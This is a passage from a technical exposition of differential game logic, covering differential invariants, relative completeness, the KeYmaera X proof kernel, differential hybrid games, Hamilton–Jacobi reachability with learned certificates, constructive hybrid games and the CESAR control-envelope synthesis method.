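The car's equations have polynomial solutions, which is unusual. With air resistance, braking follows v′ = −B − kv² for some k > 0. The solution for v then contains a tangent and the solution for x contains a logarithm, and Tarski's algorithm doesn't cover either function.

*Differential invariants* avoid solving the equation. To show that a quantity p which starts at or below zero stays there, one differentiates p, replaces x′ and v′ with the right-hand sides of the differential equation, and checks that the result is never positive in the domain. For the braking car, p is v² − 2B(m − x), and its rate of change is

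`2v(−B − kv²) + 2Bv = −2kv³`

The domain includes v ≥ 0, so this is never positive and the car stays in J. The proof needs only polynomial arithmetic, and the old invariant still holds under the new physics.

The check has to cover the whole domain, not just the boundary where p = 0. Suppose x′ = 1 and x starts at 0. Then x² ≤ 0 holds at the start, and the derivative of x², which is 2x, is zero there. But x leaves 0 immediately, so x² ≤ 0 stops being true.

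Sometimes the derivative has the right sign only because of another fact about the motion. In a *differential cut*, the prover first proves that fact and then adds it to the domain. A *differential ghost* adds an auxiliary variable with its own differential equation, which can make it possible to express a suitable invariant. These methods carry over from dL because the only choice during such a motion is when to stop.

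### Safety claims that cannot be joined

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is nine metres from two boxes, one in each lane of the road. It can no longer stop, but it can still choose its lane:

`lane := 1 ∪ lane := 2`

One engineer proves that the car can avoid the box in lane 1 by taking lane 2. Another proves that it can avoid the box in lane 2 by taking lane 1. Both proofs are correct, but the car will hit a box because both lanes are blocked.

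In dL, [α]φ and [α]ψ together imply [α](φ ∧ ψ), because each formula covers every run of α. In a game, the controller's guarantee ⟨α⟩φ means only that she has *some* strategy for achieving φ. Her strategy for ψ may be different, so she may not be able to achieve both at once.

Proofs of ⟨α⟩φ and ⟨α⟩ψ can be combined if Angel makes the same choices in both, in every state where she has a choice, because one strategy then achieves both goals. For example, always braking keeps the car short of two red lights if it can stop before each of them. If the choices differ, the engineers must prove ⟨α⟩(φ ∧ ψ) directly. By monotonicity, a proof of this joint claim also yields both separate ones.

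Turning the strategies into tests, as in the dL model, doesn't help with the boxes. The test for the first box permits only lane 2 and the test for the second permits only lane 1, so a controller that must pass both has no permitted action. The joint dL claim is then true only because the program has no complete runs.

Platzer identifies every axiom and rule of dL that fails for games. He states the failures for [α], where Demon must win. The table swaps the players, so Angel must win.

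| Law | What it says about dL guarantees | Game and conditions for which Angel's version fails |
|---|---|---|
| K | if α guarantees φ → ψ and α guarantees φ, then α guarantees ψ | `(x := 1 ∪ x := 0); y := 0`, with x = 1 for φ and y = 1 for ψ |
| Barcan | if α guarantees φ for each value of z, then α guarantees φ for all values of z at once | `x := *`, with x ≠ z for φ |
| Necessitation | if φ is true in every state, then α guarantees φ | `?false`, with any valid φ |
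| Vacuity | if φ is true and α changes none of its variables, then α guarantees φ | `y := 0; ?y = 1`, with x = 0 for φ |

K and Barcan fail for the same reason as the claims about the boxes. In the game for K, Angel can make x = 1 true, and she can make "if x = 1 then y = 1" true by setting x to 0, but she cannot make y = 1 true. In the game for Barcan, she can avoid any one number that somebody names in advance, but she cannot avoid every number. Similarly, a robot that can avoid a pedestrian at any given spot may be unable to avoid a crowd.

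Necessitation and vacuity fail because Angel can get stuck. She loses at the test `?false` even if her goal is trivial. Platzer repairs vacuity by adding the assumption ⟨α⟩true, which means that she can finish the game without breaking a rule. The car's proof avoided the issue because J included the assumptions about A, B and T, even though no move changes them.

A form of induction that works in dL also fails for games. In dL, if "φ now implies φ after one more round" holds after any number of rounds, then φ persists once it is true. Suppose a battery holds two units of charge, and in each round Angel either uses one unit or drains the battery completely. She can keep the statement "if there is charge now, I can have charge after one more round" true after every round. It is true at the start because she can use just one unit. If she instead drains the battery at once, it stays true because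 there is no charge. But she cannot keep the battery charged. The induction rule is sound because it requires a proof that Angel can restore the invariant from *every* state where it holds, including those that her strategy would avoid.

### What "complete" means here

The calculus is *sound*, meaning that every formula it proves is valid. Platzer proves this by checking each axiom against the corresponding clause for winning regions. The axiom [α]φ ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬φ is the determinacy theorem, and the fixpoint rule holds because the winning region of a loop is the smallest candidate.

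*Completeness*, the converse of soundness, means that every valid formula has a proof. dGL cannot be fully complete. The formula ⟨(n := n − 1)*⟩ n = 0 is true exactly when n is a natural number, so dGL can express ordinary arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any sound calculus for dGL whose proofs a computer can check leaves some valid formulas without a proof.

Platzer proves *relative* completeness instead. Suppose a logic L can express every dGL formula, and the calculus can prove the translations of claims about single differential equations. Then the calculus can prove every valid dGL formula, given the valid formulas of L as extra axioms. One suitable L has differential equations and an operator for smallest and largest fixpoints, but no games.

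Relative completeness is much weaker than completeness. The proof system takes the valid formulas of L as extra axioms, but no algorithm can list them, so a hypothetical oracle has to supply them. L must also be at least as expressive as dGL, so deciding whether a formula of L is valid is no easier in general. The theorem also provides no method for finding a proof and no bound on its length.

Platzer's proof does establish that no rule about games is missing. It needs the oracle only for invariants of loops that the opponent controls, properties of differential equations, and some claims that a number with a certain property exists. For a loop, the proof uses the winning region as the invariant, written as a formula of L. The car's winning region is a short polynomial inequality, but real arithmetic cannot describe the winning regions of some other games. An engineer who cannot prove a true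 claim should therefore look for a better invariant rather than a new axiom.

### Games express more than programs

dL can serve as L for games without loops and for games without an opponent, so every question about those games reduces to one about programs. It cannot serve as L for all games, because Platzer proves that dGL is strictly more expressive than dL. Every dL formula is also a dGL formula, but some dGL formulas have no equivalent in dL.

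The proof uses a game in which the players take turns naming real numbers. Angel wins if the list of numbers named so far ever satisfies a given condition. The list can grow to any length. Platzer writes this game in dGL with a single loop. He packs the whole list into one real number and uses differential equations to let each player pick the next entry.

A dL formula, by contrast, is equivalent to one that combines differential equations with a fixed number of "for every" and "there is" quantifiers over real numbers. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis showed that games of unlimited length define sets that no such formula can define. Nested dL operators are limited in the same way, since they can describe only a fixed number of exchanges with another driver.

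The result is about the two languages as a whole, so a particular game may still have an equivalent in dL. For example, the car's winning region can be described without any modal operator.

### Parikh's axioms and a proof that failed

Platzer's calculus extends the one that Parikh proposed for his own game logic, in which basic games are mere symbols. Parikh conjectured that his axioms were complete without an oracle, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

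Validity in Parikh's game logic is decidable, so a computer can in principle test any formula without using the axioms. It is an open question whether the axioms alone can prove every valid formula. The relative completeness theorem for dGL does not answer this question, and *Completeness for Game Logic* (Enqvist, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) calls that theorem a result "of a rather different nature".

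Researchers had proved completeness for the logic without the dual operator and for the logic without loops. Completeness is much harder to prove with both, because smallest and largest fixpoints can then alternate to any depth. Enqvist and colleagues announced a proof for the full logic. They translated a valid game formula into the modal μ-calculus, a logic with explicit fixpoint operators, and started from a proof of the translated formula in a system called Clo. They then converted that proof, through three intermediate systems, into one that uses Parikh's axioms. Bahareh Afshari and Graham Leigh had introduced Clo in 2017 and argued that it was complete.

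Kloibhofer (2023), in *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo*, gives a valid formula that Clo cannot prove. A branch of a Clo proof may end when it returns to an earlier line, provided that labels on the formulas record a suitable repetition in between. The formula consists of two alternatives, and every attempted proof keeps returning to this pair. Both members of the pair descend from the first alternative on some branches and from the second on others, and labels that let one kind of branch end do not fit the other.

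This removed the starting point of the 2019 argument but did not refute Parikh's conjecture, since nobody has found a valid game formula that his axioms fail to prove. Hansen, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Poiger describe the question as still open in *Many-valued coalgebraic dynamic logics* (2025).

*Complete Game Logic with Sabotage* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2024) gets around the problem by adding a move with which a player claims a basic game for herself. If her opponent later tries to play that game, he loses, and if she reaches it herself, she skips it. With this move, game logic becomes exactly as expressive as the modal μ-calculus, and its calculus is complete. The paper also gives a complete calculus for Parikh's original logic, but it extends his axioms, so the conjecture about the original axioms remains open.

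In 2000, Igor Walukiewicz published a completeness proof for the modal μ-calculus that does not depend on Clo. *Tableau Consequence under Positive Contexts* (Tamura, 2026) reconstructs it in a more modular form. Both proofs first rewrite formulas into a special normal form, and Tamura lists as open whether this step can be avoided. The question matters for game logic because Enqvist and colleagues think its more rigid notation is unlikely to have a similar normal form.

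Incompleteness does not make a dGL proof less reliable. It can leave a true claim without a proof, but a calculus can prove a false claim only if it is unsound.

### KeYmaera X and what one has to trust

A bug in the software that applies a sound calculus can still lead it to accept a false proof. KeYmaera X therefore separates finding a proof from checking it. A small *kernel* contains the axioms and rules, and no other part of the program can mark a formula as proved. When the prover appeared in 2015, the kernel had about 1,700 lines of code. The rest of the program, which is much larger, searches for invariants, runs proof strategies and displays the results. A mistake there can make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot create a false theorem. An engineer, a search program or a language model can therefore propose the steps without affecting soundness.

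The kernel can be this small because of *uniform substitution*, a rule that Alonzo Church described for first-order logic. Many provers implement each axiom as a piece of code that recognises a pattern and checks its exceptions. KeYmaera X instead stores each axiom as one concrete formula with placeholder symbols, such as

`⟨a ∪ b⟩P ↔ ⟨a⟩P ∨ ⟨b⟩P`

A single procedure replaces the placeholders with actual games and conditions. It must reject replacements that would change what a variable refers to. For example, in the repaired vacuity axiom, p ∧ ⟨a⟩true → ⟨a⟩p, p may not depend on anything that a changes. Replacing p with x ≥ 0 and a with x := x − 1 would yield the claim that a non-negative x stays non-negative after subtracting 1, which is false for x = 0.5. The procedure rejects this replacement because the game changes x. All axioms use the same check, so the programmers only have to implement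 it correctly once.

Platzer's original dGL calculus substitutes formulas for predicate symbols, and he later extended substitution to symbols that stand for whole games. In 2019 he published a proof, which the proof assistant Isabelle had checked, that the extended method is sound. The proof covers the method's mathematical definition, but the kernel is a separate program that might not match the definition.

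A user of KeYmaera X also relies on an external arithmetic solver, usually Mathematica or Z3. The prover passes the final formulas about real numbers to the solver and accepts its answer. The algebra for the car can be checked by hand, but a larger model can produce formulas that nobody could check that way. A bug in the solver could lead the prover to accept a false safety claim, even if the kernel has no errors.

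The compiler that builds the kernel and the computer that runs it also have to work correctly. So does the parser, which turns the engineer's text into a formula. If the parser misread the scope of a dual operator, the kernel could correctly prove a claim about a different game.

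## When both players steer continuously

In the games so far, Angel, the controller, and Demon, the environment, act only between motions, except to decide when a motion ends. The road slope that Demon chose, for example, stayed fixed for a whole round. This suits a computer that reads its sensors twice a second, but not wind, which can shift at any moment while a pilot keeps correcting for it.

In a *differential game*, both players feed input into a differential equation at every instant. Suppose a drone's height x follows x′ = u + d, where Angel controls u through the rotors and Demon controls d through the wind. Both players can change their inputs as often and as abruptly as they like. Each pair of inputs produces its own path, whereas a motion in an ordinary hybrid game can follow only one path from a given state.

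Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games by studying pursuit problems, many of them military, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. He published a textbook on the theory in 1965. In his "homicidal chauffeur" game, the driver of a fast car that cannot turn sharply tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly.

### Who sees whose input

In the game x′ = |u − d|, Angel chooses u, Demon chooses d, and each choice must be −1 or 1. Angel wants x to grow, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies at every instant. If she sees d first, she picks the opposite value and x grows at speed 2. If Demon sees u first, he copies it, so the most she can guarantee is speed 0.

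In continuous time there is no next move, so "seeing" must be defined carefully. If each player's input can depend on the current state, the game may have no outcome. Suppose x′ = u, and Angel's rule is u = −1 if x ≥ 0 and u = 1 otherwise. From x = 0, no motion fits the rule. The state cannot stay at 0, because its velocity there would be −1, and it cannot leave, because on either side the rule moves it back toward 0.

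*Differential Hybrid Games* therefore uses input signals, which fix a player's input at each time. Under mild conditions, any pair of signals, one from each player, produces exactly one path. A *nonanticipative strategy* turns the opponent's signal into a signal of one's own. If two of the opponent's signals agree up to some time, the replies to them must also agree up to that time, so a reply can depend on the opponent's past and present input but not on the future. For example, a player may answer d(s) with −d(s) but not with −d(s + 1). In the game with |u − d|, the winning player wins by using the opponent's present input.

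The order stops mattering under *Isaacs's condition*, which requires that for every state x and every vector p,

`max_u min_d p · f(x, u, d) = min_d max_u p · f(x, u, d)`

Here f is the right-hand side of the differential equation, and p · f is how fast the state moves in the direction p. Angel commits first on the left side, and Demon commits first on the right. For f = |u − d| and p = 1, the two sides are 0 and 2. For f = u + d they are equal, because each player's best input doesn't depend on the other's. They are also equal whenever the two inputs enter the equation in separate terms. If the condition holds, the best score that a player can secure, such as the drone's final height, is the same whichever player commits first, so the drone does no worse by reacting to gusts only after they have moved it.

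### Adding differential games to dGL

Platzer adds differential games to dGL as a building block and calls the result *differential hybrid games*. In these games, Angel can set the rotors twice a second while Demon changes the wind continuously, which is often more realistic than giving both players continuous input. Suppose u lies between −2 and 2, d lies between −1 and 1, and Angel must keep the drone within 0.1 metres of its starting height. She can do this with continuous input because she can always outpower the wind. If she has to fix u for half a second, Demon can push in the same direction as the rotors and move the drone at least half a metre.

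Platzer's notation gives one player, whom he calls Angel, both the sight of the opponent's current input and control of the clock. In a safety claim these advantages should go to the environment, so in his paper the controller is Demon. A dual around the whole game restores the roles used here:

`steer = (x′ = f(x, u, d) &ᵈ u ∈ U & d ∈ D)ᵈ`

In this game, Angel chooses u from the set U. Demon sees u, chooses d from the set D, and decides when the motion ends. He must set a finite time limit in advance, but he picks the actual stopping moment while watching the motion.

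That last freedom can decide who wins. In one of Platzer's examples, a car starts at −9, drives forward at a speed between 1 and 2, and must be strictly between −1 and 1 if the game ends at a time between 4 and 8. If the opponent announced a single end time in advance, the driver could be in that interval when it came. But the opponent can check the car's position at time 4.1. If the car is not yet in the interval, he ends the game. If it is, he waits until time 7, by which point the car must have left.

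The formula ⟨steer⟩F is true in a state if, for every time limit and every nonanticipative strategy for Demon, Angel has an input signal that keeps F true up to the limit. Theorem 2 of *Differential Hybrid Games* extends the equivalence ¬⟨α⟩¬φ ↔ [α]φ to all differential hybrid games. These games are therefore consistent and determined, meaning that exactly one player has a winning strategy from each state.

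The proof adds only one case to the proof for ordinary hybrid games. This case is short because a win for one player in a differential game is defined as the negation of a win for the other. "Angel wins" therefore means that no nonanticipative strategy of Demon's defeats her. Her signal may depend on which strategy he uses, information that a real autopilot cannot have, so the theorem does not provide a program for the drone. The order of moves still decides who wins the game with |u − d|, as it does in matching pennies played in turns.

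### Differential game invariants

An ordinary differential invariant avoids solving an equation by checking a rate of change. *Differential game invariants* do the same when both players supply input. For a condition g ≥ 0, let g′ be the rate of change of g, with f(x, u, d) in place of x′. If in every state

`∃u ∈ U ∀d ∈ D g′ ≥ 0`

then Platzer's rule yields

`g ≥ 0 → ⟨steer⟩ g ≥ 0`

So if Angel always has an input that keeps g from falling, however Demon responds, she can keep g ≥ 0 for as long as he likes. If the condition combines several inequalities, the same input u must work for all of them.

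The order of the quantifiers matches the order of the moves, and swapping them would make the rule unsound. A counterexample to the swapped rule is x′ = |u − d| − 1, where u and d can each be −1 or 1 and the condition is x ≥ 0. For every d, some u makes x grow at speed 1, so the swapped test succeeds. But Demon chooses d after seeing u, so it can set d = u and make x fall at speed 1.

For the drone, let U be [−2, 2] and D be [−1, 1], with x ≥ 0 as the goal. The requirement is

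`∃u ∈ [−2, 2] ∀d ∈ [−1, 1] u + d ≥ 0`

With u = 1, the worst gust brings the sum down to 0, so the requirement holds and the drone can stay off the ground forever. If gusts range over [−3, 3], the sum can fall to −1 even with u = 2, so the rule does not apply.

Here the claim itself is false in every state. If Demon sets d to −3, the drone sinks by at least a metre per second, so he only has to wait. Platzer's rule for *differential game variants* can prove this. By this rule, a player who decides when the game stops can reach a goal if, in every state outside it, he can move toward it at some fixed minimum rate, whatever the opponent does. Demon's rate here is at least 1, so he can bring x down to −1.

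In other games the claim is true but the requirement fails, because the requirement has to hold even deep inside the safe region. Suppose gusts are as strong as the drone's height, up to 3. At 3 metres they overpower the rotors, so the requirement fails. But below 2 metres the drone can always climb, so it never has to touch the ground. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, give more flexible rules for dL, which has no opponent. Their rules let a safety margin h shrink as long as it satisfies an inequality such as h′ ≥ −h, which forces it to shrink more slowly as it nears zero. They show that control barrier functions, which engineers widely use to build safe controllers, are a special case.

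### When the rule can be trusted

The rule requires that the sets U and D be compact (bounded and including their boundaries), that f be bounded, and that the condition Angel maintains be either open, as with >, or closed, as with ≥. Without compactness, a player may be able to approach a result without reaching it. For example, if x′ = −xu and u has no upper bound, a controller that starts at x = 1 can bring x arbitrarily close to 0 within a second but can't make it reach 0.

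These side conditions are not sufficient for closed conditions. Let x′ = 2u + d, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and write the condition x = 0 as −x² ≥ 0. The rate of change of −x² is −2x(2u + d). Choosing u = −1 when x is positive and u = 1 when x is negative keeps this rate nonnegative, and at x = 0 the rate is zero. The requirement therefore holds everywhere, and the rule implies that Angel can hold x at exactly 0.

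Angel cannot keep x at 0. Demon answers with d = 1 when u is at least 0 and with d = −1 when u is negative, so x always moves at speed 1 or more. Angel can keep x as close to 0 as she likes by reversing u quickly. The soundness proof uses the best score that she can approach, which is enough for a strict inequality. Platzer recognises that ≥ needs a further argument, but the one he gives does not rule out this example. An engineer can avoid the problem by proving a strict condition, such as x² < 0.01, or by finding one fixed input that works in every state, as u = 1 does for the drone.

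### An airship in the wind

Platzer's main example is an airship that must avoid a round obstacle. Suppose the obstacle has radius 1, the wind blows at speed 1, turbulence can add at most 1/2 in any direction, and the propeller can add at most 3/4. Angel steers the propeller and Demon steers the turbulence. Being outside the obstacle is not an invariant, because just upwind of the obstacle the wind alone is stronger than the propeller.

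The invariant that works keeps the airship out of a wedge. The wedge's tip lies 4 units upwind of the obstacle's centre, and its sides touch the obstacle and continue downwind. The distance comes from an estimate. The propeller exceeds the turbulence by 1/4, so the airship takes 4 units of time to move one radius sideways, and the wind carries it 4 units in that time.

Outside the wedge, the airship is on the safe side of at least one of the two lines that bound the wedge. Angel steers at right angles to that line, away from the obstacle. The wind pushes the airship towards the line at speed 1/4 and the worst turbulence adds 1/2, so the propeller's speed of 3/4 cancels them. The same heading works everywhere on that side of the line, so the problem with closed conditions does not arise.

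In the full model, Demon can also change the wind and the obstacle between motions, as long as the airship is outside the new wedge. He can always meet this condition by placing the obstacle far away, so Angel never wins just because Demon has no legal move. But the proof does not cover an obstacle, such as a mountain, that comes into view when the airship is already inside its wedge.

### Computing the winning region numerically

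Somebody had to think of the wedge. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead computes the winning region numerically, as control theorists have long done for aircraft. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, describe the usual set-up. A function g measures the safety margin and is positive in safe states. V(τ, x) is the smallest margin over the next τ seconds if Angel tries to keep it large and Demon tries to make it small. She can stay safe for that long wherever V is positive. V solves the equation

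`max(∂V/∂τ − H, V − g) = 0, where H = max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)`

and equals g when τ = 0. V can never exceed the present margin g. Where the worst moment is still to come, V changes with τ at the rate H, which is the best that Angel can secure against Demon's worst reply. The solution often has kinks where it has no derivative, which is one reason why mathematicians took decades to establish how equations of this kind, which go back to Isaacs, relate to his games.

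The method gives the winning region without requiring a guessed invariant, and the slope of V gives Angel's best input in each state. But it covers only a fixed time horizon. For the drone in gusts of up to 3, V = x − τ. With a horizon of one second, a drone at 5 metres counts as safe, although Demon can bring it down within six seconds. Platzer also objects that numerical solutions contain errors of unknown size. A differential game invariant covers every duration and involves no approximation, but someone must find the invariant before the rule can check it.

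The computation needed for a numerical solution grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For two aircraft whose relative position and heading take three variables, Givens and colleagues used a grid with 81 points per variable, or about 531,000 points in total. The same resolution would take about 280 billion points for six variables and about 6 × 10²⁴ for the thirteen variables of their quadrotor model.

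### Certifying learned approximations

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network. Training adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the equation at randomly sampled points. But where the learned V is too high, it can label an unsafe state safe. When Givens and colleagues described the two aircraft with six variables, DeepReach's V was at or below the true value in only 47% of states.

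Their own method, ConDR, trains the network toward a *subsolution*, a function for which both terms inside the maximum are at most zero. A subsolution never exceeds the true V, so it never labels an unsafe state safe. Platzer's soundness proof uses the same fact. If his requirement holds, g itself is a subsolution, because g does not change with τ and H is never negative.

ConDR's V was at or below the true value in 99% of the six-variable states. The researchers then used the learned functions as safety filters, which take over the controls when V is no longer positive. They recorded these collision rates from starting states that nobody had verified as safe:

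| System | Variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

A collision may have been unavoidable from some of these starts. But in the six-variable system, ConDR also collided from 2.1% of verified-safe starts when the other aircraft flew towards it, and from 7.8% when that aircraft used a learned strategy.

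A learned V gives a guarantee only if its error is bounded everywhere. If the left side of the equation never exceeds δ, the true unsafe region lies within the states where the learned V is at most δ times the horizon. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 samples, which gives 99.9% confidence that the bound holds on 99% of the sampled space, but Demon may be able to steer into the remaining 1%. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes a similar probabilistic correction for DeepReach. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilistic enumeration to find states that a network misjudges, then retrains the network. This enlarged the certified region on every benchmark.

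An error bound that holds in every state requires a proof. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that either proves an error bound over the whole region or returns a possible counterexample. The method then trains the network further near that counterexample. The paper's worked example has two variables, no opponent and a network with 16 neurons. The solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes and one of 0.243 in 92 minutes. For a bound of 0.2187, it found a counterexample that further training could not remove. Larger networks make the solver's formulas harder to solve, so the method cannot yet handle systems like the quadrotor.

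One can also certify a learned safe region without knowing how close it is to the true one. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes using mixed-integer optimisation to check that every state in the region satisfies the safety constraints and that the system can remain in the region. A region that passes both checks is an invariant, even if it is much smaller than the winning region.

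## From a winning strategy to control code

If the claim ⟨game⟩ safe is true, Angel, the controller, has a winning strategy. A proof certifies the claim, but a car also needs a program that picks an action from the current readings. Gödel's theorem implies that some true claims have no proof, and a sound proof can show that a strategy exists without giving one that a computer could follow.

In the following game the proof is easy and the program is impossible. Demon names a natural number n, and Angel answers 0 or 1:

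`⟨n := ⊗; (?n ∈ ℕ)ᵈ; (x := 0 ∪ x := 1)⟩ (x = 1 ↔ H(n))`

H(n) stands for "computer program number n eventually halts", which dGL can express because it can express arithmetic. Program n either halts or doesn't, so Angel can win by answering 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell these two cases apart for every n, so no controller can carry out this winning strategy.

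The proof relies on the law of excluded middle, which lets us assert "P or not P" without evidence for either. An argument from determinacy has the same gap, because it doesn't specify any of Angel's moves. The proof about the car and the red light avoided both problems by specifying braking as the action in every state.

### Proofs that contain the strategy

Constructive logic drops the law of excluded middle. A constructive proof of "A or B" must show which one holds, and a proof that a number with some property exists must supply such a number. Such proofs can be run as programs, a connection that logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence. *Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) applied this correspondence to games with discrete moves. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) then added differential equations, which gave constructive differential game logic,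 or CdGL.

In CdGL, a proof that Angel wins α ∪ β must include a computable rule for picking the branch from the current state, and for x := * it must include a way to compute the value. If Angel controls a loop, the proof usually uses a quantity that shrinks by at least a fixed amount each round, which guarantees that her program stops. If Demon controls the loop, the proof includes an invariant and the moves Angel makes to restore it. Only the player whose winning strategy is being proved has to play computably. The opponent may choose any real number, even one that no program can compute, because the opponent usually represents a physical environment rather than a program.

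Determinacy does not survive this change. Consider the direction of the theorem that turns the absence of one strategy into the presence of another:

`¬⟨α⟩¬φ → [α]φ`

If α is the test ?true, which changes nothing, the determinacy axiom reduces to ¬¬φ → φ. This law is not valid in constructive logic, because a refutation of ¬φ need not contain evidence for φ. Bohrer and Platzer therefore drop the axiom and explain the dual operator directly as an exchange of roles, with ⟨αᵈ⟩φ ↔ [α]φ as the basic law.

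No program wins the halting game for Angel, yet Demon cannot win it either. So when a constructive claim fails, the engineer cannot conclude that the environment can defeat the controller. The engineer has to prove that separately.

Consistency still holds. Bohrer and Platzer define a function that takes a strategy for each player in the same game, plays the two against each other and returns a final state in which both players have reached their goals. No state satisfies both φ and ¬φ, so the players cannot both have winning strategies when these are their goals. The same function shows how a computer would execute the strategies.

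### Comparing real numbers

A controller constantly compares numbers, for example to check whether the distance to the light is large enough. A program can always decide such a comparison for rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), but for real numbers it has only better and better approximations. If two real numbers are equal, no finite number of approximations will prove it. Classical proofs freely use the law that f is less than, equal to or greater than g, but for this reason the law fails in CdGL.

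Cutting a cake is a good illustration. Demon cuts it into pieces of size x and 1 − x, and Angel takes one:

`⟨x := ⊗; (?0 ≤ x ≤ 1)ᵈ; (a := x ∪ a := 1 − x)⟩ a ≥ 1/2`

With rational numbers, as in *Constructive Game Logic*, Angel compares the pieces and takes the larger. If the sizes are real numbers and Demon cuts very close to the middle, she may never find out which piece is larger. But for any positive ε that she fixes beforehand, a program can always establish at least one of x > 1/2 and x < 1/2 + ε. She takes the first piece if the program establishes x > 1/2 and the second if it establishes x < 1/2 + ε, so she gets at least 1/2 − ε. She can still compute the size of the larger piece, max(x, 1 − x), as accurately as she likes, because that doesn't require knowing which piece it is.

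For many controllers the limitation is harmless. Let s be the amount by which the car at the red light exceeds the condition for safe acceleration. A program cannot always decide whether s ≥ 0, but for any ε > 0 it can always establish that s > 0 or that s < ε. If it establishes s > 0, the car may accelerate. If it establishes s < ε, the car brakes, which is safe from any state where it can still stop. When s lies between 0 and ε, the program may establish either one, and both lead to a safe action, although the car sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

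The difficulty is greater when the goal is exact. In Bohrer and Platzer's main example, a car starts at rest at position 0 and must stop exactly at g without passing it. In each round, Angel picks an acceleration between −B and A, and Demon lets between T/2 and T seconds pass. Without the lower limit, Demon could keep the car from ever arriving by halving the duration each round.

Angel's strategy uses the smaller of A and B, called C, as her rate for both speeding up and slowing down. A car that accelerates from rest at rate C has speed √(2Cx) at position x, and a car that can still stop by g has speed at most √(2C(g − x)). The two curves meet at the midpoint. With C = 2 and g = 100 metres, the speed there is 14.1 metres per second. Angel accelerates until the next round could take her past the midpoint. From then on, she computes the largest acceleration that is safe even if Demon uses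 the full T seconds. A lower limit on her speed at each position guarantees a minimum amount of progress per round, so she arrives after finitely many rounds.

Bohrer and Platzer can prove that she stops exactly at g because their proof compares values using minimum and maximum, which are computable. If a proof needs to decide between cases, the usual solution is to prove a weaker goal, such as stopping somewhere between g − ε and g, which is as precise as any real car could be.

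### Putting the strategy into the model

Existing tools can generate monitors and control code from a proof about a hybrid system, which has no opposing players. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, show how to apply these tools to games. Their *inlining* operation takes a game and a constructive proof that Angel wins it, and replaces each of her choices with the move the proof prescribes, leaving only Demon's choices open.

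Suppose both players push a cart on a track that runs from l to r. Demon pushes first, and Angel has to keep the cart at its starting position x₀:

`⟨( (L := −1 ∩ L := 1); (R := −1 ∪ R := 1); {x′ = L + R & l ≤ x ≤ r}ᵈ )×⟩ x = x₀`

She wins by always pushing the opposite way. Inlining this strategy turns the game into an ordinary dL claim, where "motion" is the differential equation with its domain:

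`[( (L := −1; R := 1; motion) ∪ (L := 1; R := −1; motion) )*] x = x₀`

Bohrer and Platzer prove three properties of inlining. The result is a hybrid system because it contains no dual operators, it satisfies the postcondition that Angel's proof established, and any other postcondition it guarantees is one that Angel can achieve in the original game. All three are needed to rule out trivial constructions. The program ?false has no complete runs, so it satisfies every postcondition, including any that Angel may be unable to achieve in the original game. The original game itself has the last two properties but may contain dual operators.

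The third property also helps prove that Angel can achieve two goals at once. Separate proofs that she can achieve φ and that she can achieve ψ are not enough, as the car with a box in each lane showed. But an engineer can inline the strategy for φ and check whether the resulting system also guarantees ψ. If it does, Angel can achieve both. The check fails in the two-box example, where she cannot achieve both.

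The theorems do not cover games whose tests contain further games, though Bohrer and Platzer know of no practical need for the most general kind. Writing the proofs by hand was also laborious until Bohrer and Platzer built Kaisar, a proof language and checker for CdGL, which they describe in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). A user writes the strategy as a program and adds the reasons it works next to the relevant lines, and Kaisar checks that the program is a legal way of playing the game. Bohrer and Platzer used it to redo and extend earlier case studies of driving in one and two dimensions. Bohrer's doctoral thesis adds a tool that generates code from such proofs.

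### Why a set of safe actions is more useful

Always braking is a winning strategy for the car at the red light and is easy to code, but it is useless because the car never gets anywhere. A better single strategy might save fuel, but it would have to change whenever the operator's priorities changed, and each new version would need a new proof.

A *control envelope* avoids this by giving a set of safe actions for each state. It is a program that leaves choices open, and all its runs are safe, so any controller that stays within it is also safe. The dL program for the car, with its test χ, is an example. A single proof about the envelope covers controllers that minimise fuel, controllers that minimise delay, and controllers too complicated to verify directly. It also covers a neural network if a filter blocks actions outside the envelope.

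A larger set interferes less. An envelope that allows only braking is sound, and so is one that permits acceleration only when the road is clear for ten kilometres, but both are stricter than safety requires. The hard part of designing an envelope is finding conditions that are no stricter than necessary. Engineers usually know which actions a system has and how it moves, but finding the exact conditions takes insight, and first attempts are mostly wrong.

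### CESAR: filling in the blanks

CESAR, the algorithm of Kabra and colleagues, finds these conditions automatically. The engineer supplies a model with blanks, as in the train example:

`assumptions ∧ □ → [( (?□₁; act₁ ∪ … ∪ ?□ₙ; actₙ); plant )*] safe`

The first blank □ is for the precondition I, and the others are for the guards. In a solution, I must be an invariant that proves the claim, and at least one guard must hold in every state where I holds. Setting I to "false" meets both requirements, since the claim then covers no states. CESAR therefore looks for the largest possible I and, among solutions with the same I, the most permissive guards.

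Any two solutions have a common improvement, which allows every state that either I allows and, in each state, the actions that either solution would permit there. This works because both solutions serve the same goal, unlike the two strategies for the boxes. A best solution also exists, and dGL can express it. The paper lets Demon play the controller. With the players exchanged, so that Angel is the controller as usual, it is

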